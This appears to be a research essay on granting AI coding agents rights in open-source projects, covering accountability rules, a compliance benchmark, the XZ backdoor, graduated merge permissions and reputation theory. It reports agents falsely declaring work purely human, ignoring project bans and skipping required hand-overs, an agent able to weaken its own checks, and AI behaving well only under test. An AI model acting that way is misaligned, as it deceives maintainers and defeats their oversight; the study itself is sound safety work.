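These rules mostly concern contributions, and the clauses on who may hold rights are fewer and vaguer. The Apache Software Foundation's *Committers' FAQs* describe a committer as "an individual who has write access" to a project's code, which seems to assume that the individual is human. Apache Steward, a project now called Magpie that builds agent tools for maintainers, states this explicitly. Its draft *Principles of agentic interaction for open-source maintainers* (2026) defines a maintainer as "A human with write access (or comparable governance authority)" and adds that bots and agents do not qualify. The definition applies to Magpie's own framework, which other projects can adopt, and does not bind the rest of the foundation.

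Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, has addressed the related problem of people being promoted for an agent's work. *Committer Requirements regarding AI code* (Ravichandran, 2026) announced that patches must "demonstrate the committer's own ability to produce high-quality code", whether or not AI wrote the first version. Candidates must be able to reason through their changes and respond to reviewers' comments independently. These are conditions for promotion, so they apply directly to rights that a developer would otherwise earn with an agent's record.

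Even the stricter projects make exceptions for narrow tasks. LLVM's council approved a bot that uses language models to maintain one set of build files. Apache Steward's draft lets a project merge some changes automatically, such as formatting fixes and repaired links, but only after a human has confirmed every step for two release cycles and an assessment has found the project healthier and "not just faster". Security changes are never eligible. In these exceptions, the projects don't require a person to answer for every change because they judge that some changes can do very little damage.

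Putting a human's name on an agent's work can also hide the agent. In *CLA Bot and AI Agents*, a discussion among Python developers, commits that listed GitHub's Copilot agent as their author failed the automatic check for a signed contributor agreement, so the contributor rewrote them to pass. In Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, Burns (2026) complained in *Updates to the AI usage policy* that having to re-author his Copilot commits felt like "busywork". Such rewriting gives the project a person to hold responsible, but unless that person also notes the tool, it removes the label that would have shown later reviewers that an agent was involved.

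### Whether agents follow the rules

A rule only restrains an agent directly if the agent reads it and acts on it. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, built a test of this called RepoComplianceBench. They collected 455 rules from 102 open-source communities, then chose 106 real issues (reported problems) from 49 repositories. Each issue tested one of four types of rule:

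- refuse to contribute where the project bans AI contributions
- disclose the use of AI truthfully
- run the checks that the project requires
- hand a reserved step over to a human

The researchers tested four agents: Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenCode with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. Each received the issue and a copy of the repository from before the fix, and had to produce commits and a pull request description. In the basic condition, nobody pointed the agent to the rules. In others, the researchers added a general reminder or the exact clause to an instruction file that the agent loads at the start. Finally, they told each agent that had broken a rule in the basic condition which clause it had broken, and gave it one chance to correct the violation.

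The table gives the lowest and highest compliance among the four agents. The last column counts runs that complied at once and runs that complied after the correction.

| Rule | No help | Clause quoted | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0% | 0–10% | 0–23% |
| Disclose | 17–40% | 20–77% | 55–97% |
| Run checks | 4–92% | 8–92% | 90–100% |
| Hand over to a human | 0% | not measured | 0–33% |

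Without help, the agents opened the file containing the rules in only 12 of 347 runs, excluding those in which it loaded automatically. Yang and colleagues summarise their results by saying that disclosure and checking later rose to between 77% and 100%, but their detailed results are less even. Reminders and quotations had almost no effect on checking, which improved only after a correction. GPT-5.3-Codex reached only 55% on disclosure even after a correction, because it often named the wrong company's model as the author.

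Refusal rates hardly improved. When told that the project banned AI contributions and asked to withdraw, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew in 7 of 30 cases and GPT-5.5 in none. The claim in the paper's opening summary that agents never refuse is therefore slightly too strong. Yang and colleagues have only thin evidence for their view that greater ability makes an agent more reluctant to withdraw, because the two Codex agents they compare differ by only two runs in 30. The results on handing over to a human are even less certain because they come from nine or ten runs per agent.

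Their explanation, which they did not test, is that agents readily add a step to work they have done but resist undoing it, perhaps because training rewards finishing a task and never rewards stopping. The experiment also put the agents in a conflict, since the user had asked for a fix and the project did not want one. A human contributor can resolve that conflict by walking away. The experiment treated finished commits as a submission, so in real use a person could still decide not to send them, although with an operator like MJ Rathbun's no one would be there to decide.

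### Enforcement outside the agent

Clearer wording will not stop an agent that sees the ban and contributes anyway. Yang and colleagues recommend controls that work whatever the agent does. For instance, a project can require human review before any merge, set up an automated check that blocks merges, or have a bot close pull requests that an AI wrote. The bot must first recognise an agent's work, which is often impossible when the agent uses a developer's account. Required review avoids this problem because it covers every change, whoever wrote it.

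The Apache draft tells agents not to merge their own work even if they have permission to. An agent with merge rights can ignore that instruction and put a change straight into the code, whereas an agent without them can only propose one. A project that wants this rule followed should therefore not give agents permission to merge their own work.

Projects can also act earlier, by limiting who may send them code. In February 2026 GitHub added settings that let a project turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators, people it has already given access. This blocks unknown agents without anyone having to identify them, but it also blocks human newcomers, who then have no way to build the record that projects use to decide whom to promote. LLVM takes the opposite approach and credits its growth partly to granting commit access liberally.

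Vouching, which the terminal program Ghostty requires for new contributors, is a compromise between the two. The newcomer does not need a long record, and the person who vouches risks some of their own standing. That makes it harder to use a reference like Kai Gritun's, which was the agent's own list of merges. But vouchers can only judge by what they know. Lasse Collin knew Jia Tan's work better than anyone and would presumably have vouched for it in 2022. A vouch for a developer also does not cover an agent that later works through the developer's account, unless the project includes this in what the voucher promises.

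### Hidden agents, unread approvals and Jia Tan

Critics point out that these rules bind mainly the people who admit to using an agent. In RepoComplianceBench, some agents ticked a box saying the work was purely human. Spaleta argued that a strict ban in Fedora would "only serve to keep people from talking about how they use it". Lightspill, a reader of the LWN article, answered that communities do punish forbidden behaviour when they discover it, and could require authors to affirm in each commit that they had not used a language model.

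Lightspill's rule would probably work on developers who care about their standing, and it would give a project clear grounds for removing someone who lied. But anyone planning an attack would sign anyway. Maintainers can check people more thoroughly at promotion than at a pull request, because they promote few people and have time to spend with each. A long conversation about the code would be harder to fake than written replies, though it would not reveal a capable human who intends harm. It also would not protect against a stolen account, which may be what happened in Fedora.

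A named person can also approve changes without reading them. The Apache draft concedes that a project that merges agent output unread "has the wording but not the substance". Apache Steward's draft warns that a maintainer who lets an agent handle 200 pull requests in ten minutes, without confirming each action, is delegating committer authority to a program. It therefore forbids standing approvals and requires the agent to show every proposed action. But it also allows maintainers to approve the whole list with one keystroke, so a tired maintainer could follow the rule without reading anything.

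The usual reply is that maintainers who know they will be blamed have a reason to read the changes they approve, and if they don't, the project knows whose rights to remove. That is an advantage over an agent nobody can trace. But it may not do much to motivate an exhausted volunteer, because losing an unpaid job that already takes too much time is a weak threat.

Jia Tan is the hardest case for this view. Jia Tan had a name and a signing key, answered questions, understood the code and appeared to take responsibility for it. When the backdoor was discovered, all of this could be traced only to an account, because the "named person" in an open-source project is often known only by a name. Checking legal identities would have made the attack harder, but it would also exclude honest contributors who prefer a pseudonym, and a well-funded attacker could use someone who has real identity documents.

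Defenders of the human requirement can still answer that the deception took Jia Tan more than two years of skilled work, and that an attacker would no longer have to do that work if projects promoted agents openly. This is a reasonable argument for the requirement, but it weakens as agents get better at passing for people. Projects can most easily exclude agents that are openly identified as agents, and an attacker has little reason to use one of those.

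The requirement helps more when a maintainer lends rights to an agent. In that case the project already knows the maintainer, and the question is who answers for the agent's actions. The rules in the table make it hard for a maintainer to blame the agent afterwards.

Mike McGrath, a vice president at Red Hat, objected to the requirement itself in Fedora's *Council Policy Proposal* discussion, asking why the project should rule out a system "proven to be 99.999% correct in its contributions" from making final decisions. Such accuracy would answer the complaint about poor code, but it would not provide a person to hold responsible for the remaining errors or show how the system behaves when someone tries to deceive it. Shambaugh does not regard the human requirement as permanent. In his reply to MJ Rathbun's pull request, he wrote that the trade-offs would change as AI became more capable and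 reliable, and that Matplotlib's policies would adapt.

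## The view that agents should earn wider rights step by step

An agent that reliably corrects documentation may still be a poor judge of login code. Some software companies would therefore grant agents rights for one kind of change at a time. An agent could merge one kind of low-risk change once it had a good record with that kind, and then be considered for the next. It would lose the permission if its results got worse. Open-source projects have always promoted people in a similar way, though the rights they give are broader and harder to take back. More data supports this view than supports the demand for accountable people, but most of it comes from companies' private code, where mainly employees submit changes.

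### The case for lighter checks on some changes

Agents already write more code than people can comfortably read. Khosravani and Mockus surveyed more than 180 million repositories and found 315,426 projects with at least one commit attributable to AI between December 2025 and April 2026. Within those projects, AI's share of commits rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March, not counting older kinds of bot. Both figures leave out agents whose commits aren't marked as AI. Companies report much higher shares for their own code. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, says in *AI is approving our pull requests* that over 93% of pull requests in its two main codebases are "Agent-driven", a term it does not define.

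Supporters argue that reviewing every change the same way wastes attention on safe ones. Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a repository at the web-hosting company that receives over 400 pull requests a week. People had approved more than half of them without a comment, and 18% in under five minutes, while the average change waited 29 hours to be merged. Vercel says that reviewers both agree on what to build and check that it works, and that most changes to a mature codebase need only the check, which AI can do well. If reviewers no longer have to approve every small change, such as one to a button, they have more time for riskier ones, such as changes to payments.

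Vercel calls its old mandatory reviews "theater", but its figures don't fully support that claim. A careful reviewer who finds nothing wrong may also approve without a comment, so the lack of comments doesn't show how many of those reviews were worthless.

PagerDuty's *Before AI Ships Code, Show Me the Receipts* (2026) gives the most detailed method for judging an agent by type of task. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling outages, sorts pull requests into ten categories, from documentation to changes to a database's structure. It also gives each change one of five impact levels, based on how far it reaches and how hard it would be to undo. This makes fifty groups, so an agent's success with documentation does not count as evidence about billing code. A language model assigns the labels twice, first from the plan for the change and then from the finished code.

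For each group, PagerDuty records how often a person approved the agent's work without asking for changes. A group qualifies for automatic approval only after it has enough examples, and only while its approval rate stays above a set threshold. A person reviews everything else. PagerDuty acknowledges that the rate can mislead, because people may immediately approve both excellent changes and changes they haven't read.

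### What happened when a company doubled its pull requests

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports on 802 developers at an unnamed business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to help double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025.

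AI probably doesn't account for all of this increase. The researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues in the same months. Their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times, but two other methods gave smaller effects that were not statistically significant at the 5% level. The company also offered unusually good conditions, with no spending limits on AI tools and many new repositories.

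The merge rate drifted from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as roughly flat. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Review changed far more:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests had grown 3.1 times and the number of reviewers only 1.5 times. Late in the study the company also began approving some changes automatically.

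Supporters of lighter checks can take this as evidence that many of the lost reviews had achieved little. That inference is reasonable for faults that people notice quickly, because developers would have had to reverse more of the extra code if it had been breaking the product. He and colleagues also checked whether authors were more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, and found no meaningful difference.

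Flat revert rates are much weaker evidence about hidden harm, because someone has to notice a problem before reverting the change that caused it. An attacker designs a change so that nobody will want to revert it. The first backdoored version of XZ Utils was public for about a month before Freund reported it, and during that time it would have counted as a successful release by this measure. If people read less code, they also have fewer chances to find its flaws. The researchers who measured these rates warn that their measures miss defects, incidents and effects on maintainability, and that a rapid rise in pull requests dilutes the share that are reverts.

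The share of commits that developers later reverse also varies between agents. In the open-source projects that Khosravani and Mockus examined, developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of human ones. For OpenHands, the rate was 1.38%, compared with 1.03% for people in the projects where it was used. A project that relies on such records should at least keep separate ones for each agent.

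### Who has granted agents these rights

Vercel gives the most complete account of such a grant. At first, a language model labelled every pull request as high or low risk, but the labels didn't affect merging, and the company spent about three weeks improving the model's instructions. Engineers could then see the labels and report mistakes. Vercel stopped requiring a person's approval for low-risk changes only after these two stages. A person must still approve changes to logins, payments, security or infrastructure, and any pull request that touches 100 or more files.

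Vercel decided beforehand to end the trial if the revert rate rose above 5.1%, if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks of deployed versions a week, or if team sentiment turned negative. The first two limits were three times the usual rates. None of this happened, and an agent now reviews and merges 58% of pull requests in that repository without a human reviewer.

Developers reversed none of the 671 low-risk changes that skipped review and two of the 513 similar changes that people reviewed. Vercel calculates that the true reversal rate for unreviewed changes could still be as high as 0.6%, which would mean one or two reversals a week at around 230 such merges a week. One rollback during the trial involved an incident, but the classifier had labelled that change high risk and a person had approved it.

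Vercel also never automatically approves changes from first-time contributors or other authors it doesn't trust. Its system therefore depends on knowing who submitted a change as well as what kind of change it is. If an open-source project that accepts code from strangers followed the same rule, it would have to keep most of its reviews.

Intercom says its AI reviewer approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer. In the first four weeks of wider use, 497 changes written by Claude passed automated approval and went into production. The system rejects large changes, and the engineer who ships a change remains responsible for watching it and undoing it if necessary.

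Intercom also reports that developers reversed 0.53% of AI-written changes to its server code, compared with 5.39% of human-written ones. It presents this as a sign of quality, but if agents handle nearly all routine changes, the changes people still write by hand may be the hardest.

Other companies keep people more involved in merging or describe their systems in less detail. Benjamin Stark writes that a bot at the software company Ona approved its first low-risk pull request on 13 March 2026, but that an engineer still merges the changes. *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, from the marketing-software company Customer.io, describes a system that approves changes within set limits and sends the rest to people.

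A personal agent called Bob is unusual because it merges its own work. *Earning Merge Authority* (Bob, 2026) describes how the agent asked its creator, Erik, for this right on 6 March, and he answered "Continue." The request covered changes to documentation, tests and the automated workflows in the agent's own repository. The post justifies the grant by citing over 1,700 work sessions and a 98.6% acceptance rate. It reports no incidents, but it was published on the day the arrangement began, and its results cover ten sessions, about a day's work.

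| Case | What AI may do without a person | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Vercel | Approve and merge low-risk changes | High-risk changes and those from untrusted authors |
| Intercom | Approve small changes that then go into production | Large changes; watching what happens after release |
| Customer.io | Approve changes within set limits | Changes beyond those limits |
| Ona | Approve low-risk changes | Merging |
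| Bob | Merge some of its own changes in its own repository | Production code in shared repositories |
| PagerDuty | Nothing yet; the system only collects evidence | Every merge |

These cases are few, and all the accounts come from those who run the systems or, for Bob, from the agent itself. They may also overlap with the research, since the anonymous company in He and colleagues' study could be one that has published its own account. None of the accounts describes an established open-source project that gave an outside agent commit rights because of the agent's record, or an agent that is allowed to publish a numbered version for other people to install.

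The last difference matters because the companies rely heavily on being able to undo mistakes. At Intercom, merged code reaches production in 12 minutes on average, so merging is almost the same as publishing, but the company runs the service itself and can restore the previous version. A library's maintainer can withdraw a bad release but cannot remove it from every computer that has already installed it.

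### A possible ladder and its demotion rules

No company in the table has published a ladder that leads all the way to releases. Their rules and the XZ case suggest what one might look like for an open-source project:

| Step | Evidence required | What triggers demotion |
|---|---|---|
| Propose only | A known operator and a separate account for the agent | Hiding the use of AI, or repeatedly ignoring the project's rules |
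| Merge documentation or dependency updates after tests | A long run of human-reviewed changes of that type that needed no correction | Reverts above a limit set in advance, or an attempt to merge any other type of change |
| Merge in named directories | A similar record in those directories, confirmed by people who read a random sample closely | A serious fault in a sampled change, or an attempt to alter the checks themselves |
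| Prepare a release that a person publishes | Several trial releases that someone else could rebuild from the public code with the same result | Any file in a release that the public code cannot account for |

The project would also start again with closer checks whenever an agent's operator or model changed. Otherwise, an account could gain wider rights based on the record of a different operator or model. Ona has a related rule, under which replacing the AI model counts as a material change to its policy and needs approval from the head of product design and engineering.

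The number of clean changes an agent needs depends on how rare failures have to be. If an agent makes *n* similar changes and none fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Showing that fewer than 1% fail therefore takes around 300 clean changes. Vercel's repository produces that many low-risk changes in less than two weeks. Bob (2026), in *Autonomous PR Management*, reports producing 20 to 40 pull requests a month across several repositories, so it would need at least seven months even if all were of one type.

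A small project that used PagerDuty's fifty groups might never fill most of them. It could merge the groups or accept an agent's record from other projects, but then it would know less about how well the agent does the work it wants to hand over. The calculation also assumes that the agent will keep behaving as it did during the trial, which is doubtful if the operator wants the agent to pass.

File type is also a poor guide to risk. Vercel counts tests as low risk, and Bob may merge changes to anything in a test folder, but Jia Tan hid most of the XZ backdoor in test files. Bob may also merge changes to the workflow files that run its repository's automated checks, so in principle it could weaken the checks its next change must pass, as in the third stage of the XZ pattern. A more cautious second step would let an agent merge only changes to text that people can read, and leave test data,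 build scripts and workflow files to people.

Dependency updates, which bring in newer versions of other people's software, are also a doubtful choice for an early step. PagerDuty places them towards the low-risk end, and they do tend to be small and repetitive. But an agent that accepted every update that passed the tests could have brought in the backdoored XZ release soon after it appeared, and waiting a week before accepting updates would not have prevented this.

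PagerDuty points out a difficulty with demotion: once an agent merges without approval, the project stops collecting the approvals that justified the permission. The company plans to have people review a sample of automatically merged changes, and suggests occasionally returning whole groups to full review to check whether the agent still does as well. It also wants its engineering leaders, not an automatic rule, to decide when to withdraw permission. A volunteer project may have no one available to make that decision, so it might be safer for permission to lapse automatically when a limit is exceeded. Changes would then wait for a person's approval until somebody restores the permission.

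### Checks that weaken without a decision

Projects without written steps for widening an agent's rights often do not review every change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyses repositories from 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. Someone other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For people who run fleets of agents, whom the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell below 30%, or to about 40% in repositories that stayed active throughout. But this group's rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such tools were in use, so agents cannot explain the whole gap between the two rates.

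*On Autopilot?* (2026) found something similar in open source. Most pull requests that people had made with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from developers with little or no ownership of the code got through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, though some may have been simpler changes. This is the opposite of earning rights step by step, because the people with the shortest record in the project faced the lightest checks.

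Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, compared how core and peripheral developers use agents. They collected 9,427 closed pull requests by four agents, up to August 2025, from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They counted developers as core if their share of their project's authored and reviewed pull requests was in the top fifth of the sample.

Core developers seem to follow an informal version of this step-by-step approach. Documentation and tests made up 42.7% of the agent work they accepted, while peripheral developers divided theirs almost evenly between documentation, tests, bug fixes and new features. Projects accepted about 72% of pull requests from each group. Peripheral developers merged 19.1% of the agent's changes without running any automated checks, while core developers did so for 11.2%. A rule that lets agents merge "after tests"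 would need to require that tests exist and have run.

The study also shows that the same developer usually gave the agent its task and merged the result. This was true of 6,337 of the 6,819 accepted pull requests (93%), and Cynthia and colleagues compared the use of automated checks only within that group. In nearly all the accepted pull requests, then, the agent's work entered the project through rights its user already had, and no second person had to merge it.

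It is less certain how often that user corrected the code. Cynthia and colleagues report that developers accepted about 74% of the agents' pull requests unchanged. They count 1,653 modified pull requests in their results, which fits that figure, but mention 4,339 in their description of the method, which would mean that developers changed most of them.

As developers gain experience with agents, they also give them more freedom on their own computers. In February 2026 Anthropic published a study of how people supervise Claude Code. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let the agent act without asking in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

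The same experienced users interrupted the agent more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's text as reprinted by The Greek Courier, gives the rate as 5% of turns for people with around ten sessions and 9% for more experienced ones. Anthropic sees this as a shift from approving every action in advance to watching and stepping in. The higher rate counts against the idea that people stop paying attention as they gain experience. But an interruption helps only if the user is present and notices the problem in time. Stepping in late does little harm when the agent is editing local files, but it may be useless once the agent has published something.

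Newer figures suggest that approving actions one at a time is becoming the exception. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and that 62% of users have either used that mode or told the agent not to ask again before running system commands. In auto mode, now the default on several plans, a classifier judges the agent's actions instead. Anthropic says its own and outside research suggests this is safer than the way people typically handle the prompts, which may well be true given how many of them switch the prompts off. If the user is a maintainer, these settings also affect how freely the agent can use any release rights the maintainer has lent it.

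## What a clean record shows about an agent's next change

A long clean record is good evidence that a contributor isn't careless, but almost no evidence about whether the contributor is behaving well only until the rights are worth misusing. Supporters of gradual promotion are thinking of carelessness when they treat an agent's clean record as evidence that its next change will be sound. People who worry about another XZ Utils are concerned with deliberate misuse, and they point out that Jia Tan had a good record too.

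### Honest mistakes and the 3/n rule

The rule that *n* clean changes limit an agent's failure rate to about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence, assumes that the agent has a fixed chance *p* of getting any one change wrong and that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. The chance of *n* clean changes in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1%, the chance of 300 clean changes is about 5%, so a clean record of that length rules out a failure rate above about 1% with 95% confidence. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

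The upper limit on the failure rate falls slowly as clean changes accumulate. It is still 10% after 30 clean changes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. One failure among 300 changes raises the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The rule assumes that future changes will be like past ones, that the agent will make them under the same conditions, and that somebody would have noticed a failure. The first assumption can easily be wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out that an agent can inflate its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. The paper separates reputation, an agent's public history, from trust, the threshold someone sets before handing over a particular task.

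Before promotion, an agent's record also reflects a maintainer's reviews and corrections. OpenClaw's maintainers, for instance, often rewrote contributions before merging them. Once the agent merges alone, nobody makes those corrections, and the old failure rate may no longer apply.

The last assumption can greatly change the result. If reviewers and users notice only one failure in ten, 300 clean changes put the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 10% instead of 1%. Few projects know what share of their failures they notice, and the chance of noticing a well-hidden backdoor may be close to zero.

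### A contributor who waits

Suppose a project has 1,000 newcomers. Of these, 890 never make a harmful change, 100 are careless and get 1% of their changes wrong, and 10 are patient adversaries who do only good work until they have rights worth abusing. With these invented numbers, we can work out how many in each group would still have a clean record after a given number of changes.

After 300 changes each, only about 5 of the 100 careless newcomers still have a clean record, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. All 890 faultless newcomers have one, and so do all 10 adversaries. The project now has about 905 candidates with spotless records:

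| Clean changes | Faultless | Careless | Patient adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89% | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 95.0% | 3.9% | 1.1% |
| 300 | 98.4% | 0.5% | 1.1% |
| 1,000 | 98.9% | under 0.001% | 1.1% |

This follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence. Evidence favors one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. A careless contributor would probably have slipped up by now, so a clean record counts against carelessness. Faultless contributors and patient adversaries were both certain to have clean records, so there are still 89 faultless contributors for each patient adversary however long the project waits. The adversaries' share of contributors with clean records rises slightly, because careless contributors drop out of that group.

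A clean record still helps a project avoid promoting someone careless or hostile. The chance of picking such a person at random is 11% among the original newcomers and about 1.6% among those with 300 clean changes. But most of the remaining danger comes from adversaries, who can do far more damage than someone who makes ordinary mistakes.

The result also depends on the starting share of adversaries, which nobody knows. That share may be higher among candidates for promotion than among newcomers, because honest volunteers are more likely to lose interest than attackers with a goal. If only one honest or careless newcomer in twenty stayed long enough to make 300 changes, while every adversary did, adversaries would make up about 18% of the candidates. The figure would be lower for agents, because boredom wouldn't make honest operators' agents drop out. But agents also make waiting easier for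 attackers, so more attackers may try.

### When a reputation is worth cashing in

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, modelled a person who must decide whether to trust someone with uncertain motives and can judge those motives only by what the other does. Even an enemy benefits from becoming credible through useful services, because acting like a friend creates more opportunities. Sobel also describes when it is worth exploiting that reputation. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who apply such ideas to secret intelligence, report that in the models that followed, exploitation typically comes after an early period of building trust. A hostile contributor who does two years of useful work is therefore behaving as the theory predicts.

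Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, studied a game with a fixed number of rounds in which strictly rational players had no reason to build a reputation. Adding a small amount of uncertainty about the players' payoffs was enough to make them build one.

*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) applies the same reasoning to a model of AI agents that sell services. An agent's reputation in the model depends on how good its ratings are and how much past work supports them, and both bring it more business. At any time the agent can keep working honestly, or take part of the value customers have entrusted to it and start again with a new or damaged identity. It stays honest only if the future income it would lose and the cost of starting again outweigh the immediate gain.

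A better reputation raises both sides of this comparison, since the agent has more to lose and customers entrust more to it. Gatta and colleagues consider requiring a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats. The deposit makes cheating less attractive but can also make honest work more expensive.

A maintainer who betrays a project immediately gains whatever one harmful release makes possible. If the project is a library installed on thousands of servers, that may be worth a great deal to an intelligence service or a criminal group. In return, the attacker loses an unpaid position they never wanted for its own sake. An agent like Kai Gritun, which uses its merges to sell paid help, would lose future customers if it lost its reputation, so its operator has some reason to behave. Reputation therefore deters commercial opportunists more than it deters the kind of attacker behind XZ Utils.

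Starting again is easy when new names are free. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied a game in which randomly paired players each choose to cooperate with or exploit the other. If both cooperate, each gets one point. If only one exploits the other, the exploiter gets two points and the victim loses one. If both exploit, neither gets anything. In each round, newcomers replace a share α of the players. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

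If the players can't change names, almost everyone cooperates, because the others can punish a cheat in the next round. If they can change names freely, a cheat can return looking like an innocent newcomer. Cooperation then survives if newcomers let established players exploit them for a while. This lowers the average score per round from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave, the average is about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. Some distrust of honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable when players can change names freely.

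Open-source projects similarly expect newcomers to do small tasks and wait weeks for a review before they are trusted. Agents weaken this safeguard because they can meet its demands so easily. Friedman and Resnick found a related problem with entry fees, since a fee high enough to deter the rich keeps the poor out. Requiring more work could have a similar effect. If a project asked for 300 accepted changes instead of 30, a volunteer might need several more years of free evenings, while an operator with an agent might need only a few more weeks.

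A reputation imported from elsewhere can cost even less. *AgentValve* (2026) discusses ERC-8004, a proposed standard for public registries in which AI agents can rate one another. It cites measurements by Xiong and colleagues in which a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent above a trust threshold of 90. Submitting a rating typically cost 5.5 US cents on the Ethereum blockchain and less than half a cent on BNB Chain, so a software project that accepted these scores would be trusting something anyone can buy.

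Friedman and Resnick prefer a solution in which each person can obtain only one identifier per community. A trusted intermediary checks the person's identity but never learns which name they use. For agents, the identifier would have to belong to the operator, because an operator can create any number of agents. This could let operators remain pseudonymous while stopping a banned operator from registering again, although someone with recruits or stolen accounts could still get around it.

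A safeguard against changing names would not have stopped Jia Tan, who needed only one name. Players in Friedman and Resnick's model do not know in advance when they will leave, so they always have a future to protect. Friedman and Resnick mention in a footnote that players who choose when to leave have a reason to cheat just before they go. An attacker who plans to vanish after one harmful release has the same reason.

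### How an agent differs from a human candidate

A person's habits usually change slowly, but an agent can change completely between two pull requests while its account stays the same. The operator can switch to another model, rewrite the instructions, clear the agent's memory or connect new tools. Kaplan (2026) points out in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* that model providers can also change a model without changing its name. Kaplan cites an experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

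If 250 of an agent's 300 clean changes came from its old model, the project has only 50 from the new one, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to 6%. Leaving out the old model's changes may be too strict after a minor update, but the account's history doesn't show whether an update was minor.

Even a change of settings can affect how an agent behaves. Kaplan gave two small open models further training on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then asked them about other subjects, such as whether they would accept being shut down. One of the models could reason step by step before it answered. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than after training on correct advice alone, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. Operators often shorten or disable reasoning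 to save money, so a clean record earned with full reasoning may not predict how an agent behaves after that change. Kaplan tested chat answers, though, and a coding agent might respond differently.

Copies of an agent also share its faults. Suppose 100 projects each give merge rights to a different person, and each person has an independent 1% chance of making a serious mistake that year. On average, one project will suffer such a mistake, and more than four almost never will. If the projects instead use copies of one agent, and a shared fault has a 1% chance of showing up that year, then in most years nothing happens, but in a bad year all 100 projects fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so the maintainers of a single project may not mind the difference, but people who depend on all 100 should.

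For the same reason, a large pooled record can be weaker evidence than it looks. Three hundred copies that each solve nearly the same problem are closer to one test repeated 300 times than to 300 separate tests. If a fault appears only with an unusual kind of input that none of the tasks contained, the number of clean changes hardly matters. One advantage of shared faults is that a failure in one project reveals the risk in all the others, and one correction may fix every copy.

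### Whether good behaviour carries over from tests

An agent may also behave differently when it can tell that someone is checking. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) compares this with Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and lowered emissions during them. The problem arises if an AI system acts as if it were planning around the test, even if it isn't conscious and doesn't want anything.

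They work through the example of a coding assistant that its developer runs on 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The developer starts with a 50% suspicion that the assistant is misaligned, meaning that it would prefer to write insecure code once in use. It passes every test. What this proves depends on how a misaligned assistant would behave:

| Assumption about a misaligned assistant | What 1,000 clean tests show |
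|---|---|
| It writes insecure code in 1% of tasks, whatever the situation | The odds that it is misaligned fall from even to less than 1 in 20,000 |
| It always knows whether it is in a test | Nothing |
| It cannot tell tests from real use | A misaligned assistant had about a 63% chance of failing; one that gets through writes about 10 insecure pieces of code in 10,000 uses |
| It sometimes sees a sure sign that use is real | Possibly nothing, because it can wait for the sign |

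The first row uses the same reasoning as the 3/n rule. In the third row, the assistant has a good chance of passing only if it misbehaves rarely, so the tests limit the damage even when they fail to expose the assistant. The calculation assumes that the evaluator recognises every piece of insecure code. Kovařík and colleagues warn that an assistant able to do harm unnoticed would pass any number of tests.

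A contributor's record is close to the case in the second row. An agent that can only open pull requests has good reason to expect a review. When it receives a release key, it can tell that its situation has changed, so more clean pull requests won't show how it would use the key.

Nobody knows how much this matters for present models. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. When researchers strengthened or weakened models' awareness of being tested, safety-relevant behaviour changed, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. In another experiment, adding or removing a model's written remarks about being tested had little or no effect on its answers.

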